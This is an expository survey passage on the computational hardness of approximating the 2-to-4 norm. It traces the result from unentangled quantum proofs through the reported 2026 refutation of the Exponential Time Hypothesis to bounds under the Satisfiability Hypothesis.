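The latest progress concerns a measure of sparsity closer to the 2-to-4 norm, the ratio √n‖x‖₂/‖x‖₁. Bhattiprolu (2026), in *Inapproximability of ℓ1→ℓ2 Subspace Distortion*, studies its largest value over a subspace. The ratio is 1 when all entries of x have the same absolute value and √n when only one entry is nonzero, and tiny entries barely affect it. Until November 2026, the known hardness results resembled those for the 2-to-4 norm. NP-hardness was known only for factors of 1 + 1/n^Ω(1), and stronger results assumed the small-set expansion conjecture. Bhattiprolu proves that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the maximum within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) unless NP problems have randomized quasipolynomial-time algorithms.

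The proof again starts from a result of Briët, Regev and Saket, that it is NP-hard to tell a subspace containing a vector with all entries ±1/√n from one that is more than 1/2 away from every such vector. The goal is a large ratio when the subspace contains one of these flat vectors, but flat vectors have the smallest possible ratio. Bhattiprolu therefore constructs a random map that makes flat vectors comparatively sparse and other vectors of the same length more spread out.

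The map samples some coordinates of x at random, computes the length of the sample, rescales it so that a flat vector always gives 1, and replaces any result below 1 with 1. The average over samples is exactly 1 for flat vectors. For a vector with a single nonzero entry, a sample of n/2 coordinates hits that entry about 39 percent of the time and then gives at least √2, so the average is at least 1.16. For a vector spread evenly over half the coordinates, large samples give almost exactly 1, but a sample of one coordinate gives √2 half the time, so the average over such samples is about 1.21.

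Vectors between these extremes need samples of intermediate size, so the test uses sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to n. It may detect a vector at only one of these sizes, so averaging over all of them reduces the gap to one over a power of log n. This is still far larger than the gap of 1/n^1.01 for the 2-to-4 norm, and quasipolynomially large instances are enough to amplify it. The test also examines large parts of the vector at once, whereas most hardness proofs combine small local checks. Bhattiprolu argues that such checks are poorly suited to excluding sparse vectors over the real numbers.

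As a corollary, maximizing a general quadratic form over the vectors with ‖y‖₁ ≤ 1 is equally hard to approximate. For quadratic forms without squared terms, such as the clique form written in the variables yᵢ, polynomial-time algorithms can approximate the maximum as closely as desired.

By duality, the 2-to-4 norm is a 4/3-to-2 norm, the maximum of ‖Ax‖₂/‖x‖_{4/3}. The new theorem differs from this problem in two ways. First, it covers input exponents equal to 1 or tending to 1 as n grows, not 4/3, although the part of the construction that detects sparse vectors with nonzero entries of equal size works for every exponent below 2. Second, it restricts x to a subspace, or equivalently allows a second matrix in the denominator, as in ‖Ax‖₂/‖Bx‖_p. Bhattiprolu expects that removing this matrix will take additional ideas, even if the theorem extends to all exponents below 2.

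Constant-factor NP-hardness for the 2-to-4 norm remained unproved in November 2026. In May, Hopkins and Tiegel listed 1 + n^(−O(1)) as the best factor with an NP-hardness proof. In August, *A Simple Algorithm for Best Separable State* (2026) gave the same kind of limit for a closely related quantum problem, which is NP-hard only up to an additive error of 1/poly(n). The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none of their titles concerns the 2-to-4 norm.

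## Constant-factor hardness from 3-SAT through unentangled quantum proofs

Barak and colleagues obtained a constant gap for the 2-to-4 norm by allowing matrices of more than polynomial size. Their reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size n into a matrix with 2^(√n · poly log n) rows, so a constant-factor algorithm for the norm that runs in time polynomial in the matrix size would solve 3-SAT far faster than any known method.

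The reduction grew out of a question in quantum computing about how short a proof can be if it consists of several quantum states that are not entangled with one another. The reasoning behind the reduction is quantum, but the reduction is a classical algorithm that takes a formula and outputs a matrix of real numbers. The formula has n variables and O(n) clauses, and the bound on clauses matters because the length of the quantum proof depends on their number.

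### Proofs made of quantum states

A state of q qubits is a unit vector with 2^q complex entries, called amplitudes. A measurement that accepts or rejects corresponds to a matrix M with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and it accepts the state x with probability ⟨x,Mx⟩. In a quantum proof system, a prover sends a state to convince a verifier that a formula is satisfiable, and the verifier measures the state. The system has perfect completeness if, for every satisfiable formula, some state makes the verifier accept with certainty. It has constant soundness if, for every unsatisfiable formula, the verifier rejects every state with at least some fixed positive probability.

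A proof consisting of a single state is not obviously shorter than a classical proof. The verifier's highest acceptance probability is the largest eigenvalue of M, which has 2^q rows. If √n qubits were enough, computing this eigenvalue would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^(√n) steps, and no algorithm that fast is known.

Several provers change the situation. In the classical case they are no better than one, since a single prover can send all the messages together. In the quantum case a single prover could entangle the messages, and the verifier has no general way to notice. If two provers promise not to entangle their states, the highest acceptance probability becomes

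h(M) = max ⟨x⊗y, M(x⊗y)⟩ over unit vectors x and y.

This is no longer an eigenvalue problem, because the vectors are restricted to products x⊗y. The same restriction is why the maximum of a quartic form can be smaller than its eigenvalue bound.

### A satisfying assignment in √n short states

Aaronson, Beigi and colleagues (2008) showed in *The Power of Unentanglement* that √n · poly log n unentangled states of O(log n) qubits each can serve as a proof that a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, with perfect completeness and constant soundness.

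Their verifier first converts the formula into an instance of 2-out-of-4-SAT, in which each clause has four literals and requires exactly two of them to be true. With Dinur's short version of the PCP theorem, this conversion turns an unsatisfiable formula into an instance where every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. The number of variables, L, grows only to n · poly log n, and each variable appears in a bounded number of clauses.

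An honest prover encodes an assignment as a state with L amplitudes, each ±1/√L, where the sign gives one variable's truth value. Aaronson and colleagues call such a state proper. An assignment to a million variables fits into 20 qubits, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

To check a proper state, the verifier takes a set of clauses that share no variables and measures which clause the state falls on. This leaves the four amplitudes of a random clause, rescaled to ±1/2. The verifier flips the signs for negated literals, then measures whether the state is (1,1,1,1)/2 and rejects if it is. A satisfied clause has exactly two true literals, so two signs are positive and two are negative. The resulting vector is perpendicular to (1,1,1,1)/2 and never causes a rejection. A clause with a three-to-one split causes a rejection with probability 1/4, and a clause with four equal signs always does.

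A dishonest prover can defeat this test by putting all the amplitude on a few variables whose clauses are easy to satisfy together. Such concentrated vectors also block a direct reduction from Label Cover to the 2-to-4 norm. The protocol excludes them by requiring about √L copies of the state, one from each prover.

The verifier pairs up the variables at random and measures each copy. Each measurement yields one pair and a sign, plus or minus. On a proper state, a given pair always yields the same sign, which is plus if its two amplitudes are equal and minus if they are opposite. If one amplitude of the pair is zero, the sign is random, so two copies that land on this pair give different signs half the time. If the amplitudes are in the ratio 2 to 1, the signs differ 18 percent of the time. The verifier rejects whenever two copies give different signs for the same pair.

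This only works if two copies land on the same pair. There are L/2 pairs of variables, so by the birthday problem, about √L copies give a constant probability of a collision, and uneven amplitudes only make collisions more likely. The square root in the final hardness theorem comes from this step.

The provers might also send different states. To discourage this, the verifier sometimes compares the first state with a randomly chosen other one by a swap test, which accepts states x and y with probability (1 + |⟨x,y⟩|²)/2, so identical states always pass and perpendicular ones fail half the time. The verifier chooses among the three tests at random, so the provers can't tailor their states to just one. The analysis depends on the promise that the states are unentangled, because entangled provers could pass every swap test and still avoid all collisions.

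The verifier learns that a satisfying assignment exists but not what it is. Aaronson and colleagues point out that if a protocol did reveal the assignment, one could run it on random states instead of the provers' states and find an assignment with probability about 2^(−√n), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Repeating this would solve 3-SAT on a quantum computer in time 2^(√n · poly log n).

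Other protocols use shorter proofs but have a smaller gap. Blier and Tapp gave a protocol for proving that a graph is 3-colourable with only two unentangled states of O(log n) qubits, but their verifier detects a false proof only with probability of order 1/n⁶. Le Gall, Nakagawa and Nishimura later found a protocol for 3-SAT with two states of this length and a gap of 1/n up to logarithmic factors, according to *Shorter unentangled proofs for Ground State Connectivity* (2017). Barak and colleagues use this protocol for their NP-hardness theorem because states of O(log n) qubits lead to matrices of polynomial size. Amplifying its gap to a constant would take about n repetitions and give a matrix of size 2^(n · poly log n), more than the number of assignments to the formula. The protocol with √n states doesn't need this amplification because its gap is already constant.

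### Replacing many provers by two

The 2-to-4 norm involves a maximum over a single vector, so the reduction can't keep √n separate provers. In *Testing product states, quantum Merlin-Arthur games and tensor optimisation*, Harrow and Montanaro (2010) replace them with two, each of which sends all k = √n · poly log n short states as one long state. Honest provers both send the same product x₁⊗…⊗x_k, but a dishonest prover may entangle the k parts.

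The verifier detects this with the product test. It performs a swap test on the first parts of the two copies, another on the second parts, and so on, and accepts only if all of them pass. Two copies of a product state always pass. If the state is entangled, each part on its own behaves like a random mixture of states, and a swap test on two copies of a mixture can fail.

Given two copies of the same state, the product test accepts with probability exactly equal to the average purity over all 2^k sets of parts. The purity of a set is 1 if its parts are unentangled with the rest and smaller otherwise. For two maximally entangled qubits, the empty set and the full set have purity 1, and each single qubit has purity 1/2. The average is 3/4, so the test rejects this state with probability 1/4.

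Harrow and Montanaro prove that the product test works for any number k of parts. If the closest product state has squared overlap 1 − ε with the given state, the test rejects with probability at least 11ε/512 and at most 2ε. Neither bound depends on k or on the dimensions of the parts. Because k grows with n, a bound that weakened with k would destroy the constant gap.

In the two-prover protocol, the verifier runs the product test half the time. Otherwise it picks one of the two long states and runs the original √n-prover test on it. A long state that is far from a product tends to fail the product test, and one that is close to a product does little better than truly separate provers would. If the original verifier accepts false proofs with probability at most s, the new one accepts them with probability at most 1 − (1−s)²/100, which is 0.9975 for s = 1/2. The new protocol keeps perfect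 completeness and only doubles the total number of qubits, but the gap between completeness and soundness becomes much narrower.

Repeating the test is the natural way to widen the gap again, but repetition can fail with unentangled provers. Consider a verifier who accepts when a swap test indicates that the two provers' states differ. The provers do best by sending orthogonal states, which the verifier accepts with probability 1/2. Two independent rounds would reduce this to 1/4, but the provers can do better if each prepares two d-dimensional systems in a maximally entangled state and uses one in each round. The two provers have then sent identical pairs, so exchanging both systems at once changes nothing, and the two swap tests must have the same outcome. Both indicate a difference with probability (1 − 1/d)/2, which is 0.495 for d = 100, so the second round barely lowers the acceptance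 probability.

The two-prover protocol for 3-SAT avoids this problem. Its accepting outcome is a sum of terms, each of which tests one prover's state against some vector u and the other's against some vector v. Harrow and Montanaro show that when a verifier with this kind of test accepts, the provers' remaining systems stay unentangled. The provers therefore gain nothing by cheating across rounds, and ℓ repetitions change the highest acceptance probability from h to exactly h^ℓ. Since 0.9975²⁷⁷ is just under 1/2, a fixed number of repetitions restores a gap between 1 and 1/2.

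The swap tests require the verifier to measure the two provers' states jointly. *Quantum de Finetti Theorems under Local Measurements with Applications* (2012) describes a version of the original √n-prover protocol, due to Chen and Drucker, in which the verifier instead measures each state separately and combines the results by a classical calculation. By a theorem of Brandão, Christandl and Yard, two provers would be no more useful than one if the verifier measured their states separately, even if it chose each measurement based on earlier results.

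### Acceptance probability as a tensor norm

Each prover now sends √n · poly log n qubits, so its state is a vector of dimension N = 2^(√n · poly log n). The verifier's procedure corresponds to an N² × N² matrix M, which a classical computer can write out in time polynomial in N by simulating the verifier's circuit. The highest acceptance probability h(M) is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1/2 if it isn't.

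Quantum information theorists describe h(M) as a maximum over separable states, which are random mixtures of product states. Mixing can't raise the maximum, since an average never exceeds the largest value being averaged. Physicists studied this problem long before the connection with 3-SAT, because separable states are the states without entanglement.

The same quantity is the square of an injective tensor norm. Write M as a sum of matrices TᵢTᵢ*, where each Tᵢ is a vector with N² entries and Tᵢ* is its conjugate transpose. Then

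⟨x⊗y, M(x⊗y)⟩ = Σᵢ |⟨Tᵢ, x⊗y⟩|².

Stacking the Tᵢ, with i as the third index, gives a third-order tensor T. For fixed x and y, maximizing over the third argument gives the length of the vector with entries ⟨Tᵢ, x⊗y⟩. The square of this length is the sum above, so the injective norm of T is √h(M). This norm is 1 for satisfiable formulas and at most 1/√2 for unsatisfiable ones.

A polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the injective norm of order-three tensors within a constant factor would thus solve 3-SAT in time 2^(√n · poly log n). Harrow and Montanaro show the same for many related problems, including estimating the ground-state energy of certain quantum systems in which every pair of particles interacts in the same way.

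### From a general tensor to ‖Ax‖₄⁴

The fourth power of a 2-to-4 norm is also a maximum of this kind. If A has rows aᵢ, then Barak and colleagues show that

‖A‖₂→₄⁴ = h(Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ ⊗ aᵢaᵢᵀ).

Each term of this matrix uses the same vector aᵢ for both provers' states. The matrix M from the 3-SAT protocol generally lacks this symmetry. Adding a multiple of ‖x‖₂⁴, as in the clique reduction, could produce the right form but wouldn't preserve a constant gap.

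Barak and colleagues instead apply swap tests a second time. Let x and y now be states of two N-dimensional systems each. Let P be the projector for the event that two swap tests pass, one comparing the first systems of x and y and the other comparing the second systems. The new matrix is

M₁ = (√M ⊗ √M) P (√M ⊗ √M),

where the first √M acts on x and the second on y.

If the formula is satisfiable, M accepts some product vector u⊗v with certainty. Because no eigenvalue of M exceeds 1, √M leaves this vector unchanged. The choice x = y = u⊗v therefore passes both swap tests, so h(M₁) = 1.

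If the formula is unsatisfiable, the maximum still occurs with x = y. Arrange the entries of √M x into an N × N array, and let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be its singular values. Their squares add up to at most 1, and the value of M₁ at this point is

½[(Σᵢ σᵢ²)² + Σᵢ σᵢ⁴] ≤ ½(1 + σ₁²).

The number σ₁ is the largest overlap between √M x and any unit product vector u⊗v. Moving √M to the other side of the inner product shows that this overlap is at most the length of √M(u⊗v), whose square is ⟨u⊗v, M(u⊗v)⟩ ≤ h(M). Hence h(M₁) ≤ (1 + h(M))/2, so a bound of 1/2 on h(M) gives a bound of 3/4 on h(M₁) in every dimension. Informally, a state near a product vector loses length under √M, and a state far from every product vector is likely to fail the swap tests.

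M₁ has the symmetric form that the 2-to-4 norm requires. Up to scaling, P is the average of (a⊗b)(a⊗b)* ⊗ (a⊗b)(a⊗b)* over random complex Gaussian vectors a and b. Put w = √M(a⊗b), scaled accordingly. Then

⟨x⊗x, M₁(x⊗x)⟩ = average of |⟨w,x⟩|⁴.

The vectors w become the rows of A. There are infinitely many at first, but a finite weighted collection of vectors a and b gives the same average, much as a limited family of sign patterns can replace all 2ⁿ patterns in the clique reduction. The size of A is then a fixed power of N.

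The last difference is that A is complex. A complex number s + it corresponds to the point (s,t) in the plane. The four-row matrix whose form is constant on the circle maps this point to four real numbers whose fourth powers sum to 1.5(s²+t²)². After rescaling, these four numbers can replace each complex output s + it without changing its contribution to the norm. This gives a real matrix with ‖A‖₂→₄ = 1 if the formula is satisfiable and ‖A‖₂→₄ ≤ (3/4)^(1/4), about 0.93, if it isn't.

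### Why tensor powers widen the gap

The two norms differ by a factor of about 1.07, so at this stage the reduction rules out only approximation factors below that. Replacing A with a tensor power raises the ratio, because the 2-to-4 norm of A⊗B equals ‖A‖₂→₄ · ‖B‖₂→₄.

The product of the best inputs for A and B attains this value, which gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, let the array X be an input to A⊗B, with squared entries summing to 1. The output is the array AXBᵀ, whose i-th row is Byᵢ, where yᵢ is the i-th row of AX. The fourth powers of the entries in that row sum to at most ‖B‖₂→₄⁴ · ‖yᵢ‖₂⁴. The remaining step is to show that Σᵢ ‖yᵢ‖₂⁴ is at most ‖A‖₂→₄⁴.

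Let x₁, x₂, … be the columns of X. The number ‖yᵢ‖₂² is the sum over l of the squared i-th entries of Ax_l. Collecting these numbers for all i gives a vector that is a sum of one vector for each column of X, and the vector for x_l has Euclidean length ‖Ax_l‖₄². By the triangle inequality, the length of the total is at most

Σ_l ‖Ax_l‖₄² ≤ ‖A‖₂→₄² Σ_l ‖x_l‖₂² = ‖A‖₂→₄².

Squaring this gives the required bound on Σᵢ ‖yᵢ‖₂⁴. Inputs entangled across the two factors therefore can't do better than product inputs, unlike in the swap-test example with two rounds.

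With k copies of A, satisfiable formulas still give norm 1, while unsatisfiable ones give at most (3/4)^(k/4). Ten copies are enough for a ratio of 2 in the norm. The extra copies make the matrix larger, but for a fixed ratio this changes only the constant in the exponent of 2^(√n · poly log n). A ratio that grows with the size of the matrix requires k to grow too.

### The theorem and its exponents

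Barak and colleagues' theorem assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that solving 3-SAT on n variables takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. If ETH holds, then for any nonnegative constants ε and δ with 2ε + δ < 1, no algorithm running in time m^(log^δ m) approximates the 2-to-4 norm of every m × m matrix within a factor of exp(log^ε m).

The condition on ε and δ follows from the size of the matrix. Write g for the desired ratio between the large and small norms. Since the number of copies is proportional to log g, the reduction gives

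log m = √n · poly log n · log g.

To rule out the factor exp(log^ε m), set log g = (log m)^ε and solve for log m:

log m = n^(1/(2−2ε)) · poly log n.

An approximation algorithm with running time m^(log^δ m) takes exp((log m)^(1+δ)) steps. In terms of the formula, this is

exp(n^((1+δ)/(2−2ε)) · poly log n).

Under ETH, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in this running time if the exponent of n is below 1. The exponent is below 1 exactly when 1 + δ < 2 − 2ε, or equivalently 2ε + δ < 1.

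The theorem trades the size of the excluded factor, set by ε, against the running time it rules out, set by δ. With δ = 0, it rules out polynomial-time approximation within factors up to exp(log^ε m) for every ε below 1/2. With ε = 0, the factor is constant and δ can be anything below 1, so under ETH even a constant-factor approximation would take nearly m^(log m) time, about the running time of the known algorithm for additive error. For the p-to-4 norms with p above 2, the NP-hardness proofs start from matrices of polynomial size and reach factors with exponents close to 1. Here the square root in log m halves the available exponent before amplification.

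An assumption much weaker than ETH is enough to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm with a constant approximation factor. Such an algorithm corresponds to ε = δ = 0 and would solve 3-SAT in time exp(√n · poly log n), so it is enough to assume that no algorithm runs this fast on formulas with n variables and O(n) clauses. Barak and colleagues stated this assumption in their abstract, and Harrow and Montanaro had used it earlier for tensors. ETH is needed only to rule out slower algorithms or growing approximation factors.

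### Extending the theorem to projectors

The theorem also holds when A is a projector onto a subspace. This case matters for the weaker (c, C) guarantee, which compares the norm with the matrix's smallest nonzero singular value. That comparison could be meaningless for the matrix from the reduction, which may have very small singular values.

Barak and colleagues remove these small values by appending a matrix B with random Gaussian entries. In expectation normalization, ‖Bx‖₄⁴ is close to 3‖x‖₂⁴ for every x at once, because the fourth moment of a standard normal variable is 3. They rescale A so that its norm is at most 1 for unsatisfiable formulas, then repeat coordinates so that A accounts for a small fraction of the output and B for the rest.

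Suppose that A contributes one percent of the output coordinates and that its norm is at least 10 for satisfiable formulas. The fourth power of the combined norm is then about 3 for unsatisfiable formulas and at least 0.01 · 10⁴ = 100 for satisfiable ones. Since B roughly preserves length, the combined matrix has no singular value much below 1. A singular value well above 3^(1/4), about 1.32, can occur only if the formula is satisfiable, and the reduction can detect it directly. Otherwise, all the singular values lie roughly between 1 and 1.32, so replacing the matrix by the projector onto its range changes the norm by a factor of at most about 1.32.

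The result is a randomized reduction from 3-SAT to distinguishing projectors with 2-to-4 norm at most 3^(1/4) + ε from those with norm at least C, for any constants ε > 0 and C. The reduction still has size 2^(√n · poly log n). The extra Gaussian rows limit how small the lower threshold can be. Barak and colleagues could not arrange for the subspace to come from the eigenvectors of a graph, so the theorem gives no corresponding hardness for small-set expansion.

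### Why this isn't NP-hardness

An NP-hardness proof needs a polynomial-time reduction, but this reduction's output is too long to write down in polynomial time. For n = 10,000, √n is 100, so the matrix would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰, even without the logarithmic factors. If P ≠ NP, 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it could still have one that runs in time 2^(√n). In that case the reduction would not show that the 2-to-4 norm is hard to approximate.

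The reduction can encode only formulas with about log² m variables in an m × m matrix, up to smaller logarithmic factors. Trying every assignment to such a formula takes about 2^(log² m) = m^(log m) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential in m. The theorem therefore shows that constant-factor approximation is at least as hard as 3-SAT on formulas of this size. Harrow and Montanaro call it an "extremely interesting open question" whether the separable-state problem also reduces to 3-SAT of this size, which would make the two equally hard.

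Proving NP-hardness by the same route would require two unentangled proofs of O(log n) qubits with a constant gap. Known protocols achieve either the short length or the constant gap, but not both. Aaronson and colleagues note that a protocol with both properties could presumably be scaled up so that two unentangled quantum proofs of polynomial length suffice for NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers have exponentially long classical proofs checkable in exponential time. Such a protocol would also have to exploit the structure of the formula, because they prove that a verifier who can only test whether individual assignments work needs proofs of at least n − O(log n) qubits in total, even from unentangled provers.

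## What remains after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Barak and colleagues' theorem assumes, is false. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that solve 3-SAT on n variables in time

2^(O(n log log n/√log n)).

The exponent in the running time eventually falls below cn for every constant c > 0, so no constant satisfies the hypothesis. Theorems that assume the hypothesis are therefore vacuous, and the hardness of the 2-to-4 norm needs another basis. An older, weaker hypothesis about 3-SAT gives hardness for the same range of approximation factors and running times.

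### The algorithms of October 2026

Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its algorithm on October 26, about three weeks after releasing a collection of results that included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared at almost the same time. An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on October 16 without human input. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments and work for clauses of any fixed length.

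Both companies formalized their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's formal proof covers a slightly weaker running time that still refutes the hypothesis. O'Donnell and Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes an 18-page proof that Mazor and Pass published in November, which uses only elementary methods.

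*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how Anthropic's method works. The algorithm divides the clauses into groups and makes a table for each group, recording which values of its variables satisfy all its clauses. If a variable occurs in several groups, equality tests check that they agree on its value. The product of all the tables and tests, summed over all possible choices of values, is the number of satisfying assignments. After some balancing, computing this sum becomes a standard problem with K nodes in which each pair of nodes shares a λ-bit string. Trying all combinations of strings takes about 2^(λK²/2) steps.

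To save time, the algorithm places the nodes in a square grid and merges either each row or each column into one node. The work needed for a merge depends on how many bits the merged nodes still share. The algorithm uses an algebraic identity to rewrite the equality tests as a sum of terms with positive and negative signs. In each term, the work for the two directions adds up to about 1/√2 of the original total, and the algorithm chooses the direction that needs less. The merged network has about the square root of the original number of nodes, and the algorithm repeats the procedure on it.

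This recursion explains the unusual running time. Each level roughly doubles log K and divides the running time's exponent, measured relative to the exponent for trying all strings, by about √2. This relative exponent therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K. Since K can be a fixed power of the formula's size, a formula with n variables and O(n) clauses takes time 2^(O(n/√log n)). The extra log log n factor accounts for formulas with many more clauses, which the algorithm first splits into sparser ones.

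The square root of a logarithm grows so slowly that neither algorithm helps at realistic sizes. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider computed from the paper's own parameters that the version with the stated running time is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. For the paper's second version, the threshold is about 2^(10^10) variables.

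Majdoddin found that, for counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's algorithm is no faster than the best earlier methods below about 2^33858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lower this threshold to about 2^420. Solving 3-SAT on any formula that fits into a computer is therefore no easier than before October. However, hardness theorems concern arbitrarily large inputs, for which the hypothesis fails.

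The refutation doesn't provide an algorithm for the 2-to-4 norm, because Barak and colleagues' reduction goes from formulas to matrices, not the reverse. Computational Complexity makes a similar point about Subset Sum and the Traveling Salesman Problem. Both reduce to 3-SAT, but the reductions increase the number of variables so much that the new algorithms give no improvement.

### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

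Stearns and Hunt proposed a weaker hypothesis in 1990, nine years before the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) concerns CNF-SAT, the version of 3-SAT that allows clauses of any length. It states that for every constant η > 0, no algorithm solves CNF-SAT on inputs of length L in time O(2^(L^(1−η))).

SH allows algorithms that save a logarithmic factor in the exponent. For example, a 3-SAT algorithm with running time 2^(n/log n) would refute ETH but not SH, because n/log n eventually exceeds n^c for every c < 1. The algorithms of October 2026 are consistent with SH for the same reason.

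After the refutation, several researchers proposed Weak ETH, which states that for every constant η > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in time O(2^(n^(1−η))). Manurangsi introduced the same statement under the name Almost-Exponential Time Hypothesis, or Almost-ETH. Karthik and Minzer (2026), in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means*, state it for formulas with O(n) clauses, the form that the reduction to the 2-to-4 norm uses.

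*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that SH and Weak ETH are equivalent. Converting long clauses to clauses of three literals lengthens a formula by only a constant factor. The harder step is to show that restricting the number of clauses doesn't make the problem substantially easier, since a 3-SAT formula on n variables can have about n³ clauses.

The usual tool for this step is the sparsification lemma, which replaces one formula with up to 2^(τn) formulas of O(n) clauses each, for any small constant τ > 0. The original formula is satisfiable if at least one of the new ones is. This was enough for ETH, but even 2^(0.001n) formulas are too many for Weak ETH, because 0.001n eventually exceeds n^0.99.

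Brunner and colleagues, following Manurangsi, let the parameter shrink as n grows. For any constant τ between 0 and 1, this gives 2^(O(n^(1−τ))) formulas with O(n^(1+Cτ)) clauses each, where C is a fixed constant. Suppose C were 10 and some algorithm solved formulas of size s in time 2^√s. Setting τ = 1/12 would give 2^(O(n^(11/12))) formulas of size about n^(11/6), each solvable in time 2^(O(n^(11/12))). The total time would also be 2^(O(n^(11/12))), which contradicts Weak ETH. More generally, an algorithm that solves sparse formulas of size s in time 2^(O(s^(1−δ))), for some constant δ > 0, yields one that solves all formulas on n variables in time 2^(O(n^(1−δ′))), for some smaller constant δ′ > 0.

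### The transfer rule

Many hardness theorems from the past 25 years depend on ETH, and Brunner and colleagues give a rule for converting them into ones that depend on SH. Let s be the number of variables plus the number of clauses in a 3-SAT formula. Suppose a reduction turns the formula into an instance of another problem in which some parameter N is at most s^(b+o(1)), where b > 0 is a constant and o(1) tends to zero. Then under SH, for every constant η > 0, no algorithm solves the other problem in time 2^(O(N^(1/b−η))) times a polynomial in the length of the instance.

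The proof substitutes s^(b+o(1)) for N, where the o(1) absorbs any factors of log s. The exponent N^(1/b−η) becomes s^(1−bη+o(1)), which is smaller than s by a fixed power of s, so the combined algorithm for 3-SAT contradicts SH.

The reduction may take time 2^(O(s^α)) for any constant α < 1, not just polynomial time, because adding this time to the total still keeps the exponent of s below 1 by a constant. The rule also covers gap problems. If a reduction of this kind maps satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas to instances with clearly different maxima, SH rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that distinguishes the two kinds of instance.

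Many theorems become somewhat weaker when SH replaces ETH. For Densest k-Subgraph, the problem of finding k vertices in a graph with as many edges between them as possible, Manurangsi had used ETH to rule out polynomial-time approximation within a factor of n^(1/(log log n)^c) for some constant c. SH rules out only smaller factors, of 2^((log n)^(1−η)). Theorems that depend on a logarithmic factor in the exponent lose that factor. For a version of the clique problem on a k × k array of vertices, ETH ruled out every running time of 2^(o(k log k)), while SH rules out only 2^(O(k^(1−η))).

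### Applying the rule to the 2-to-4 norm

Brunner and colleagues don't discuss the 2-to-4 norm. The following derivation combines their rule with Barak and colleagues' reduction, and neither paper states the result.

Under SH, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the 2-to-4 norm within any constant factor. The reduction would turn such an algorithm into one that solves 3-SAT in time 2^(√n · poly log n), which is less than 2^(n^0.51) for large n and so contradicts SH.

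The exponents matter for growing factors and slower algorithms. Under ETH, the theorem excluded approximation within a factor of exp(log^ε m) in time m^(log^δ m) = exp((log m)^(1+δ)) whenever 2ε + δ < 1. The matrix for this factor has log m = n^(1/(2−2ε)) · poly log n. With N = log m as the parameter in the transfer rule, b = 1/(2−2ε), which is below 1 because ε < 1/2, so the reduction is fast enough. The rule then excludes running time exp((log m)^(2−2ε−η)) for every constant η > 0. SH therefore rules out the approximation algorithm whenever 1 + δ < 2 − 2ε, which is the same condition as under ETH, 2ε + δ < 1.

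The result still holds over the whole range because the inequality 2ε + δ < 1 is strict. Throughout the range, the resulting algorithm for 3-SAT has an exponent of n^((1+δ)/(2−2ε)), up to logarithmic factors, where (1+δ)/(2−2ε) is below 1. For example, ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.19 give 2ε + δ = 0.99, close to the boundary, and an exponent of about n^0.992. SH rules out such an algorithm, as ETH did.

One can also ask what follows if 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(n^(1−η)) for a single value of η. The condition then becomes

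(1+δ)/(2−2ε) < 1 − η.

With η = 0.01, this excludes constant factors for δ below 0.98 instead of 1, and polynomial-time algorithms for ε below about 0.495 instead of 0.5. These thresholds approach 1 and 0.5 as η tends to zero. Since SH is stated for every η > 0, it covers all δ below 1 and all ε below 0.5.

ETH implied slightly more than the theorem stated. For constant factors, it also excluded running times of m^(log m/(log log m)^C) when the constant C is large enough. SH excludes only m^(log^δ m) with δ < 1, so it doesn't rule out reducing the exponent log m by a factor of (log log m)^C. A sharper hypothesis could restore the stronger bound. Brunner and colleagues mention a family of hypotheses due to Li, under which CNF-SAT on formulas of length L has no randomized algorithm with running time 2^(L/(log L)^c). The new algorithms refute these for c < 1/2 but not for larger c.

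The reduction for projectors adds random Gaussian rows, so combining it with a fast algorithm for the norm gives a randomized algorithm for 3-SAT. The version of the theorem for projectors therefore assumes the randomized form of SH, under which randomized algorithms with a bounded probability of error can't save a fixed power either. With this assumption, the same exponent count applies to projectors. Brunner and colleagues show that the randomized forms of SH and Weak ETH are also equivalent.

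### How fast 3-SAT would have to be

Even a refutation of SH would not necessarily undermine the result. Stearns and Hunt defined the power index of a problem as the infimum of the exponents α for which some algorithm solves it in time O(2^(L^α)). Under SH, the power index of CNF-SAT is 1. If it is instead some β < 1, the same calculation as above shows that an algorithm for the 2-to-4 norm contradicts this value when (1+δ)/(2−2ε) < β. This gives the following limits.

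| Power index β of CNF-SAT | Constant factor: excluded times m^(log^δ m) | Polynomial time: excluded factors exp(log^ε m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SH) | δ < 1 | ε < 1/2 |
| 0.9 | δ < 0.8 | ε < 0.44 |
| 0.75 | δ < 0.5 | ε < 1/3 |
| 0.6 | δ < 0.2 | ε < 1/6 |
| 0.5 or less | none | none |

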